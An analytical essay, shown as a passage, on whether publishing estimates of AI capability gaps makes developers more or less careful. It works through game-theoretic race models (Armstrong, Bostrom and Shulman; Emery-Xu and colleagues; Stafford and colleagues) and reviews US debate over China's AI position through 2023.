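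The two economists then used their estimates to simulate competitions without this pressure. Lifters generally chose lighter weights, and many succeeded less often, though some did better. The lighter choices suggest that hiding standings would reduce risk-taking, but this result comes from a simulation, not from lifters who competed without knowing their position. The lifters were also amateurs with no prize money at stake, and men reacted more strongly than women in choosing weights.

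Laboratory studies support the idea that comparison encourages risk-taking. Nishihata and Otani cite an experiment by Schwerter (2024) in which people took more risk after they saw that a peer had earned more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) states that people in contests often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. Players in its own experiment also took more risks when they were behind. Together with the weightlifting results, these findings make it plausible that a laggard would take more risks if told it was moderately far behind. The evidence is weaker for a laggard that is very far behind, because weightlifters in that position became cautious again.

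### When an organizer should reveal the standings

An employer running a sales contest can choose whether to post the scores halfway through. Posting them makes people work harder if the contest is close and ease off if it isn't, so average effort could rise or fall. In Klein and Schmutzler's model, from *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments*, the organizer's best choice depends only on how the cost of effort varies with the amount of effort.

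Suppose, for example, that contestants' scores are equally likely to be close or far apart, and that everyone works until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. That benefit is 4 if the scores are close and 0 if they are far apart. Contestants who cannot see the scores act on the average benefit, 2.

If the cost of additional effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, people who see the scores put in either 4 or 0, and people who don't see them put in 2, so average effort is the same. If the cost rises with the square of effort, people who see the scores put in either 2 or 0, an average of 1, while people who don't see them put in about 1.4, so posting the scores reduces average effort. If the cost rises more slowly than effort, posting the scores increases average effort.

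When each increase in effort is much harder than the last, an organizer who wants hard work would hide the scores, so someone who wants AI developers to race less should publish them. This case could well be the relevant one, since a company that already spends heavily on chips and electricity may find it increasingly expensive to go faster. But a lower average level of effort is not necessarily safer. In the example, publishing halves the number of occasions on which anyone makes an effort, but raises the effort on those occasions from 1.4 to 2. If accidents come mainly from the most intense periods, publishing could reduce total racing and still increase the danger.

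### How far the results apply to AI

The finding about effort is probably the one that applies best to AI. Like the firms in the models, AI companies spend money to get ahead of rivals whose products they can test, and a narrow published gap gives them a similar reason to spend more. The prediction that a distant laggard drops out is less likely to hold, because an AI developer can still sell a model that is eight months behind or release it for others to use, while the loser of a patent race gets nothing. States have even less reason to quit, since they also care about defense and independence. The Soviet Union did not withdraw from the arms race after Gilpatric announced that it was far behind.

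Standings are also much clearer in a contest than in AI. A weightlifter knows exactly who is in sixth place, while officials assessing a national AI gap have to choose among conflicting estimates, so any effect of the true gap is likely to be weaker.

Gambling in a contest also differs from cutting corners on safety. A laboratory that spends its budget on an untested design is taking a large risk with its own money, but if the design fails, the result may only be a weak model that harms nobody. A laboratory that shortens its safety tests may be making a fairly dependable gain in speed. The contest research predicts that laggards will gamble better than it predicts that they will cut corners on safety. It supports a prediction of less testing only where skipping tests would let a laboratory catch up and ordinary work would not.

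When a weightlifter attempts too much, everyone sees the bar drop, and only that lifter loses. A developer that releases a dangerous model may harm people who had no part in the race, and nobody may notice the danger for months. Because the developer bears only part of the harm, the gamble is more attractive to it than to a lifter. Yet a large enough disaster would also hurt the developer and its rivals, so even a developer that is far behind and desperate has a reason for caution that a lifter lacks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which Fudenberg returns to the subject, models this possibility by assuming that a disaster caused by the most advanced technology permanently wipes out every firm's profits, including those of a firm that had already stopped.

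## The 2013 model in which knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which a careless winner ruins everyone. They concluded that the danger increases as competitors know more about each other. This is probably the best-known theoretical argument against publishing capability gaps, but their formulas support it only in some cases.

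### The race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI gets built, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the danger.

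A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, where one unit of capability is the head start a team would need to make up for taking full precautions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six extra months to make a finished system controllable. If full precautions took only those six months, a three-month lead would be 0.5 units and an eight-month lead about 1.3. If they took two years, an eight-month lead would be only 0.33 units. Published estimates of national gaps don't include how long safety takes, so nobody can tell from the number of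 months alone whether a lead is comfortable.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets the capability range μ as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in ability, so skipping precautions gains them little. But when μ is close to zero, winning depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions, and every team ends up taking none.

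### How much safety each team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of losing to a similar rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, this gain and loss are equal unless the team is already completely safe.

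**No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams therefore choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Lowering safety by ε raises that chance by ε/μ, so the gain is ε × es/μ and the loss is ε/n. Setting them equal gives

s = μ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues thought this resembled AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

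**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x. With two teams, it is ahead of its rival with probability x/μ. Suppose both teams choose a safety level of kx, where k is a number still to be found. More capable teams then take more precautions, so scores are closer together than capabilities are, and lowering safety by ε raises the chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ). The gain is that chance times ekx, and the loss is εx/μ. They are equal when k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, the same reasoning gives

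s = x/(en − e + 1).

A weak team takes few precautions because it would rarely win otherwise, so it has little to lose by being careless.

**Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ and chooses safety level s. If the next team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must lower its own safety below s − Δ, so that is the most it can get by winning. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that the leader can safely choose any level up to

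s = Δ/e.

At an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less if it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so the leader would lose.

Safety can't exceed 1, so a team is completely safe whenever its formula gives 1 or more.

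### The average risk of disaster

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the winner's chance of causing a disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. With two teams and no information, the risk is 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e. For the other two cases, their formulas simplify to:

- Private information: 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) otherwise.
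- Public information: 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is below e, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) otherwise.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

At maximum enmity, making capabilities public never reduces the risk, and when μ is 4 it nearly triples the risk. But when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, publication reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. The abstract's general claim that danger increases with what teams know about each other is therefore false within the paper's model.

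Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the report, where they write that public information can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share more in those conditions and to keep their capabilities private otherwise. The abstract and conclusion omit this exception, and the abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice* again presents added risk from information as a surprising result. Later researchers have been more careful. Bova and colleagues say only that more knowledge *can* raise the risk, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a finding about high enmity.

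The claim that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, holds up but has little practical use. An AI company can test its own models, so it would still have private information if a government stopped publishing measurements.

### Weak winners and close rivals

Under private information, the risk comes from weak teams winning, since only weak teams are careless. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, and with two teams the chance of this falls as 1/μ². Under public information, the risk comes from a leader with a close rival, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. At maximum enmity, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk under private information to a quarter, from 33% to 8%, but cuts the risk under public information only to about half, from 42% to 23%. If capabilities are spread widely enough, public information is always more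 dangerous.

When the range of capabilities is small, every team with private information is too weak to be completely safe. At an enmity of 0.5, such a team would need a capability of 1.5, which is impossible if capabilities only go up to 1. If capabilities are public, a gap of 0.5 is enough, and a quarter of races have a gap at least that wide.

Low enmity helps much more when capabilities are public. A leader then needs a gap of e over its nearest rival to choose complete safety, and that gap shrinks toward zero as enmity does. Under private information, it needs a capability of 1 + e, which never falls below 1 because the weakest teams always have almost nothing to lose by being careless, and slightly stronger teams lower their own safety to avoid losing to them. At an enmity of 0.5, private information becomes safer once μ exceeds about 1.7, but at 0.1 it becomes safer only once μ exceeds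 about 4.1.

In this model, the case against publishing is strongest for bitter rivals whose capabilities vary widely compared with how much safety would slow them down. Vice President Vance's fear of Chinese-controlled AI suggests that enmity may be high. It is much harder to judge whether capabilities vary that widely, because nobody knows how much full safety would slow development.

### A single announcement

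These averages hide how much the effects of individual announcements can vary. Suppose two teams are racing, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A team with a capability of 1.2 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6. Now suppose this team is ahead and someone publishes the gap.

If the gap is 0.1, the leader lowers its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%. If the gap is 0.8, the leader raises its safety to 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. The chance stays at 40% if the gap is 0.6, which is half the leader's capability. In this model, a narrow published gap is always more dangerous than a wide one, but whether publishing the gap does harm depends on the level of safety the leader would have chosen otherwise.

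Publication is about equally likely to reassure or alarm a leader with a capability of 1.2. The leader's average safety across all possible weaker rivals is 0.58 after publication, barely lower than before. A leader with a capability of 2 would have been completely safe under private information, so publication can only make it less careful, and its average safety falls to 0.75. For leaders with a capability of 1 or less, the average doesn't change. At maximum enmity, all the added risk therefore comes from strong leaders who would have been careful but discover a close rival.

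The break-even gap is smaller at lower enmity. When e is 0.5, the break-even gap is a third of the leader's capability, so two thirds of the possible announcements make the leader safer. For example, a leader with a capability of 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.6 under private information and 0.72 on average after publication.

### Correcting a false belief

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know the gap between them with teams that don't know it but have accurate expectations about it. The argument that publication calms a race starts from a different situation, in which people are confident of something untrue, as believers in the missile gap were.

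The model can be extended to cover false beliefs about the gap. Suppose enmity is 1 and both teams wrongly believe that the gap is 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.1. If someone publishes the true gap of 0.5 and both teams believe it, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 50%. This benefit doesn't conflict with the idea of an information hazard, since *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) explicitly sets aside harm from false information.

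Such a correction doesn't always have to be public. At maximum enmity, the laggard takes no precautions whatever the gap, because it gets nothing if it loses. Only the leader's belief matters, so briefing the leader secretly would work as well as publishing. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing allows more safety than a secret briefing. If both teams believe the gap is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. If only the leader learns that the gap is really 0.5, it can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win. If the laggard learns it too, it also becomes more careful, so the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

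Correcting an exaggerated lead can also reduce the risk, even though it makes the leader less careful, because an overconfident leader can lose to a more reckless rival. Suppose that enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.2 and the laggard's is 0.7, but both believe the gap is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.4. The laggard takes no precautions, scores 0.7 and wins, and a disaster is certain. If the true gap of 0.5 is public, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

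The race for the atomic bomb is a partial historical parallel. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. They also suggest that uncertainty about German progress partly explains why the American program put speed ahead of safety, in a program where Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of Germany may well explain why the program started and how fast it moved, but it can't explain why the scientists went ahead with the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

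### The assumptions behind the result

In the model, the team with the better score always wins, so a trailing team that overtakes by a small margin takes the whole prize. This makes a narrow gap so dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the winning rule a strong assumption, and they found that publication can reduce risk when luck also affects who wins.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as its rivals, whereas real developers decide again with each new AI system. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper that Armstrong joined, one commenter objected that a lab might become much more careful if its leaders came to think their current work could be catastrophic. The commenter therefore doubted that teams are more dangerous when they know their own progress, but did not raise the same doubt about knowledge of rivals.

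Repeated choices affect what rivals can do with information about each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), players choose over many rounds whether to follow precautions, and a player who ignores them may be exposed and lose its customers. That risk would make a narrow gap less tempting to exploit. Competitors who meet repeatedly can also slow down together if each can see what the other is doing. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't show this benefit of openness because the race ends before anyone could respond to a rival's caution.

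The public information in the model is also exact, and it describes each team's capability before any effort goes into safety. Published gaps usually describe finished products. If two companies are equally capable and one tests its model for two months longer, that company will appear to be two months behind. Its rival might then mistake the delay for a real lead in capability.

Finally, the model assumes that every team has the same enmity toward every other. In the public case, the leader's safety depends on the laggard's enmity and not on the leader's own. This matters for national gaps because a leading American company has rivals at home as well as in China. Suppose that a domestic rival is 0.1 behind and has an enmity of 0.2, while a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind and has an enmity of 1. The domestic rival would let the leader choose a safety level of up to 0.5, but the Chinese rival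 would allow only 0.4, despite being four times as far behind. If a new estimate doubled the Chinese gap to 0.8, the leader's safety would rise only to 0.5, because the domestic rival would then set the limit. If both rivals had an enmity of 1, the domestic rival would limit the leader's safety to 0.1, and publishing a wider Chinese gap would not change it.

Competitors can also change the level of enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half its gains, and every company values the donations as highly as its own profits. Losing is then half as bad, and a leader with a published gap of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

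## Later models in which publication can raise or lower risk, 2022–2024

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the better score always wins, however small the margin. Real research also depends on luck, and competitors can wait, try again or make a deal. Models from 2022 onward add these factors, and some reverse the earlier conclusion that a narrow gap is more dangerous than a wide one.

### Adding luck to the race

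Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 model but limit it to two states, and the one with the higher score now wins only with some probability. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is decisiveness. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

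Luck matters most in a close race. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so the gain is mesε/4. The cost is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and its technology is now slightly less safe. The gain and the cost are equal when

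s = 2/(me).

At an enmity of 0.9, each state therefore chooses a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5. If m is below about 2.2, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances. If luck played no part, they would take no precautions.

The next table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.9 when both states know the gap.

| Gap | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
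|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

A narrow gap is still more dangerous than a wide one, but the difference shrinks as luck matters more. Luck also makes a wide gap a little dangerous. With m at 5 and a gap of 1, the leader takes full precautions, but the laggard takes only about a third of them and wins 16% of the time.

### Whether publication reduces the average risk

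In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less and become more careful, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. The researchers conclude that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so publication usually makes a race safer.

In their main example, which has an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range μ of 1.44, the risk curves for public and private information cross near m = 6. The differences are small. When m is 5, their formulas give a risk of about 39% with public information and 40% with private information. When m is 10, the figures are 52% and 47%. Without luck, which is the case the 2013 model describes, they are 49.48% and 49.47%, so publication makes practically no difference.

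This near-tie is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. For other values the difference without luck can be large, and the article gives a condition for when public information is the riskier. The printed condition contains (e + 1) cubed, but the strategies that the article derives for a race without luck lead to a square:

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e), for μ of at least 1 + e.

At an enmity of 0.9, the printed version implies that publication is riskier only if μ exceeds about 2.8, while the corrected version implies this whenever μ is at least 1.9. If μ is 2.5, for example, the risk is 32% with public information and 19% with private information.

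The claim that publication is safer when m is below 6 has a more serious problem. In the contest, luck comes after both states have chosen their precautions. But the article's formula for private information treats a rival's luck as part of its capability, as if the rival could foresee that luck and adjust its precautions. The formula therefore overstates how reckless states with private information would be. If m is 5 and a state's rival follows the formula, a state of average capability does better by being more careful than the formula prescribes, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium.

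Solving the private case numerically from the contest function gives a risk of about 30% when m is 5, instead of 40%. The risk with public information is 39%. When m is 3, the risk is about 12% with private information and 18% with public information. In this example, publication seems to be more dangerous at moderate decisiveness as well. These rough calculations cover only one combination of enmity and capability range, and they don't show that publication is always harmful. In the 2013 model, it reduces risk when enmity and capability range are both low. But the calculations undermine the article's argument that an uncertain race is a good reason to publish.

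In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend making capabilities public, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own, and that warning applies here. The finding that two close rivals take fewer risks when luck matters more still holds.

### When the loser's technology is also dangerous

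In the 2013 model, only the winner builds its AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's choices add to the danger, for example because both states run risky tests before either wins. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. With two equally capable states, an enmity of 0.9 and m at 5, the chance of disaster rises from 56% to 76% if the loser accounts for half the danger.

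This version probably describes AI better, since several companies release powerful models and any of them could cause harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the article, says that the winner accounts for nearly all the danger only if one developer suddenly finds the decisive method and the others can copy a safe version of it. If progress is gradual, the laggards' systems are nearly as powerful as the winner's and so nearly as dangerous.

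In the article's model, states can also differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster. A state that strongly wants to avoid one becomes less careful when its rival is less concerned, because the rival will spend less effort on safety and be harder to beat. Reports on national AI gaps sometimes describe a rival's safeguards as well as its capability. By this reasoning, publishing that a rival's safeguards are weak could make a state less careful even if the capability gap stayed the same.

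### Is AI development highly decisive?

The practical meaning of m depends on how long full precautions take. Suppose that m = 6 and both sides take equal precautions. If full precautions take six months, a developer with a one-month lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a three-month lead wins 95% of the time. If they take two years, a developer with a three-month lead wins only 68% of the time.

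Decisiveness may be high because developers already know how to make AI more capable. Emery and colleagues note that training models on more data with more computing power brings large and fairly predictable gains. If such training is enough to reach the most powerful AI, the developer with the most chips can expect to get there first. A small lead would matter even more if important abilities appeared suddenly at a certain scale, or if AI could speed up its own development.

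If nobody knows which methods will work, a laggard can find the right one first, or a leader can overlook one it already has. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. Soviet scientists discovered that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor but failed to use the discovery in their nuclear program, while Enrico Fermi did use it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also observe that leading AI labs published capabilities results and still invested in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict for close rivals. But that behavior could equally mean that the labs' enmity was low, or that their safety work took little time.

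Recent AI development has some of both features. Greater computing power gives richer developers a dependable advantage, but DeepSeek's rapid imitation of o1 suggests that a technical lead can disappear within months. It is also unclear what would count as winning. If the race has no defined end, being ahead counts as winning only until the next release, and a three-month lead is very unlikely to settle the outcome 95% of the time. Leads could still become more decisive later. A developer that believed it was one training run away from AI that could improve itself would have much more reason to skip a test than one that expected ten more years of competition.

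Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb changed in this way. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work and how long it would take. American spending rose sharply, and scientists became more secretive and more willing to go ahead despite unresolved fears. But the United States had also entered the Second World War in December 1941, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and we can't tell from this case which of them made people less careful.

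Decisiveness, or how reliably the better performer wins, is also easy to confuse with the size of the prize. *counter considerations on ai arms races* describes advocates of racing who want a national project to build AI that could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over every other country. "Decisive" here describes how much the winner gets. A bigger prize makes losing worse, which raises enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a new fighter jet. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take large risks to develop one first, because losing would leave them only slightly worse off than winning.

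### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate how information and the size of the gap affect the risks that a laggard takes.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons program | High risk: the race to build ICBMs |
| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

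The cases fit the model's prediction but support it only weakly. In the ICBM race, the United States held a false belief about the gap, which the model's private case doesn't cover. The article also counts the growing number of American missiles as risk, although it says elsewhere that its model is about races to develop a new weapon rather than races to build more of an existing one.

The evidence on the space race concerns how quickly the United States launched a satellite after Sputnik, not safety. The article concedes that the space race probably involved less risk than many other technology races. Its example of an accident is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, long after the contest over the first satellites.

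Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the race because everyone knew how far behind they were. But these countries also risked international retaliation if they joined the race and could receive useful technology if they stayed out. Public knowledge of the gap may have contributed, but the treaty changed too many other things at once for us to tell how much.

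South Africa is the least convincing of the four. It had assembled one nuclear weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990, so it was not close to the superpowers. Its program was also not fully secret, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed partly because it feared isolation or retaliation if the program was discovered. This may explain its slow pace better than ignorance of a narrow gap does.

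None of these cases includes a measurement of how much safety a government gave up after learning about a rival. They illustrate the model's categories better than they test its predictions.

### Why a laggard might become safer by catching up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, two states choose in each period whether to use the technology they have or wait until they understand it better. A state's knowledge has three levels and may rise by one level after each period. At the third level, the technology works perfectly and can't cause a disaster. Below that, a state can use either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better.

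Whether a laggard gambles depends on its enmity and on how good its current technology is. In a simplified example, a laggard at the first level will certainly lose if it waits. Gambling by using its technology now gives it a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e, the expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.5e from gambling, so gambling is better when e is above 0.2. If the chance of winning is only 5%, gambling is better only when e is above about 0.67.

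If the laggard catches up to the second level, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with perhaps a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%. It also has a fair chance of being first to the completely safe third level, so it has more to gain by waiting. At high enmity, catching up can therefore reduce the shared risk, because a state that was gambling out of desperation gets a safer way to compete.

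At moderate enmity, catching up raises the risk of disaster instead. A laggard that is far behind doesn't use its technology, because the possible gain isn't worth the risk. When it catches up, both states see a realistic chance of winning and start using partly understood versions. If enmity is lower still, both wait until the technology is safe, whatever the gap between them. Stafford and colleagues also find that a laggard with very poor technology may not risk using it even at high enmity, because doing so would hardly improve its chances of winning.

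The leader may also become more reckless if it expects the laggard to gamble, because it then has a reason to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When more than two states compete, and both their enmity and the laggard's level of technology are in a middle range, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard.

The 2013 model and *Safety Not Guaranteed* differ mainly in what a state can do when it is level with its rival. In the 2013 model, each state can only try to take fewer precautions than the other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge makes a state both more capable and better at avoiding accidents. That assumption fits a laggard that catches up through its own research and testing. It fits less well if the laggard copies a rival's methods or trains on the outputs of a rival's model, because it might gain the capability without learning much about the dangers.

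Both states in the model always know each other's true knowledge, so Stafford and colleagues compare narrow gaps with wide ones and do not compare publication with secrecy. Their results suggest that if a published estimate convinced a bitter laggard that it was too far behind to win by ordinary means but close enough to win by gambling, it might have a new reason to gamble. If the estimate convinced the laggard that it was level with its rival, it might have a reason to be patient.

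They also consider a world in which cyber espionage makes secrets almost impossible to keep. Rivals with high enmity would then often be at the same level, which could make them more careful. But laggards once too weak to gamble could become strong enough to try, and leaders would want to exploit an advantage before it leaked. These effects come from the spread of the technology itself, whereas a laggard could learn from a published measurement how far behind it is without necessarily being helped to catch up.

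### A gap that allows a bargain

Competitors might also agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader offers to share some of its ordinary AI technology if the laggard stops trying to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that would permanently change the balance of power. Stafford and Trager base the deal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, which they attribute partly to the treaty and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies.

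The bargain to share technology can work where a simple payment would fail. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead to catch. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue.

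When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable in themselves, a bargain requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses to bargain because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides prefer to cooperate. When the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard keeps racing for the benefits of ordinary advances. If those benefits were small, a distant laggard would give up and no bargain would be necessary, but in AI they are probably large enough to keep it racing.

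A published gap could help in this situation by showing both sides that a bargain is worth discussing, but it could also prevent one. If the true gap is two discoveries and an official report puts it at three, the leader might refuse an agreement that would have benefited it. An estimate that reassures a leader about taking time for safety tests might also convince it that it doesn't need to negotiate. The model doesn't predict how much testing would follow, because risk in it comes from how much research the states do and neither state chooses a safety level.

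### What each model predicts

| Model | Publishing a narrow gap | Publishing a wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader cuts precautions sharply. | The leader takes more precautions. So does the laggard, unless enmity is at its maximum. |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both cut precautions, but less when luck matters more. | The leader is careful, but a less careful laggard sometimes wins. |
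| Stafford and colleagues | At high enmity, a capable laggard has less reason to gamble. At moderate enmity, both sides take more risk. | At high enmity, a capable laggard gambles. At moderate enmity, or with poor technology, it waits. |
| Stafford and Trager | The laggard may refuse a bargain and keep racing. | The leader may refuse a bargain. The laggard then keeps racing if ordinary advances are valuable, and otherwise gives up. |

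In all four models, competitors who know the gap know it exactly, but published estimates of national AI gaps are much less certain. In the model with luck, with an enmity of 0.9 and m at 5, wrongly reporting that a rival has caught up raises the risk far more than wrongly reporting a lead. If the leader is a full unit ahead but both sides believe a report that they are level, the chance of disaster is 56% instead of 10%. If they are level but both believe that one is a full unit ahead, the chance is 64% instead of 56%, because the supposed leader takes full precautions and usually loses to a rival that takes few.

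## Estimates of China's position before and after DeepSeek-R1, 2017–2025

Formal models assume that competitors somehow learn the size of the gap between them. Between 2017 and 2023, Americans debating China's position in AI had few measurements of it, so they cited government plans, budgets and model sizes, and often drew conclusions about regulation from them. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could compare with the best American ones. The reactions to it are the closest thing to a test of how a sudden change in the perceived gap affects safety.

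### Talk of a race, 2017–2021

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies this plan as the source of American fears of losing a race. The plan described China's goals rather than its capabilities. The article also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Altman said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

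*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and that talk of a race carried its own risks. Arbel and Tokson have since described how such talk could be self-fulfilling. If American officials believe they are in a race, they invest more. Chinese officials see the investment as a threat and respond, and the Americans take the response as proof that they were right. This could happen without anyone publishing a measurement of the gap, though a number that seems to confirm the race could speed it up.

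Other writers soon repeated the warning with more confidence. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and asserts that a race, real or imagined, makes technical precautions less likely. A writer in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that falling behind was less dangerous than the perception of a race, which would prompt every country to deploy unsafe systems. At that point, these were only plausible predictions.

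Companies were already citing China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A few researchers objected that the threat was overstated. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reports that one of them, Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, thought people exaggerated China's abilities.

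The most influential official warning came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired. According to Transformer, the commission said China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request then grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. People who had worked for the commission or moved in the same circles helped write the chip export controls of October 2022.

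That is fairly good evidence of racing, but the commission did not ask anyone to test less. Its final report included a chapter on making AI systems reliable enough to trust. Schmidt was less balanced when he spoke for himself, saying in the same year that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

### The argument that China was years behind

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that one danger of regulating AI was that China might progress faster. The next month, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) argued that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that fear of China was therefore no reason to avoid regulation.

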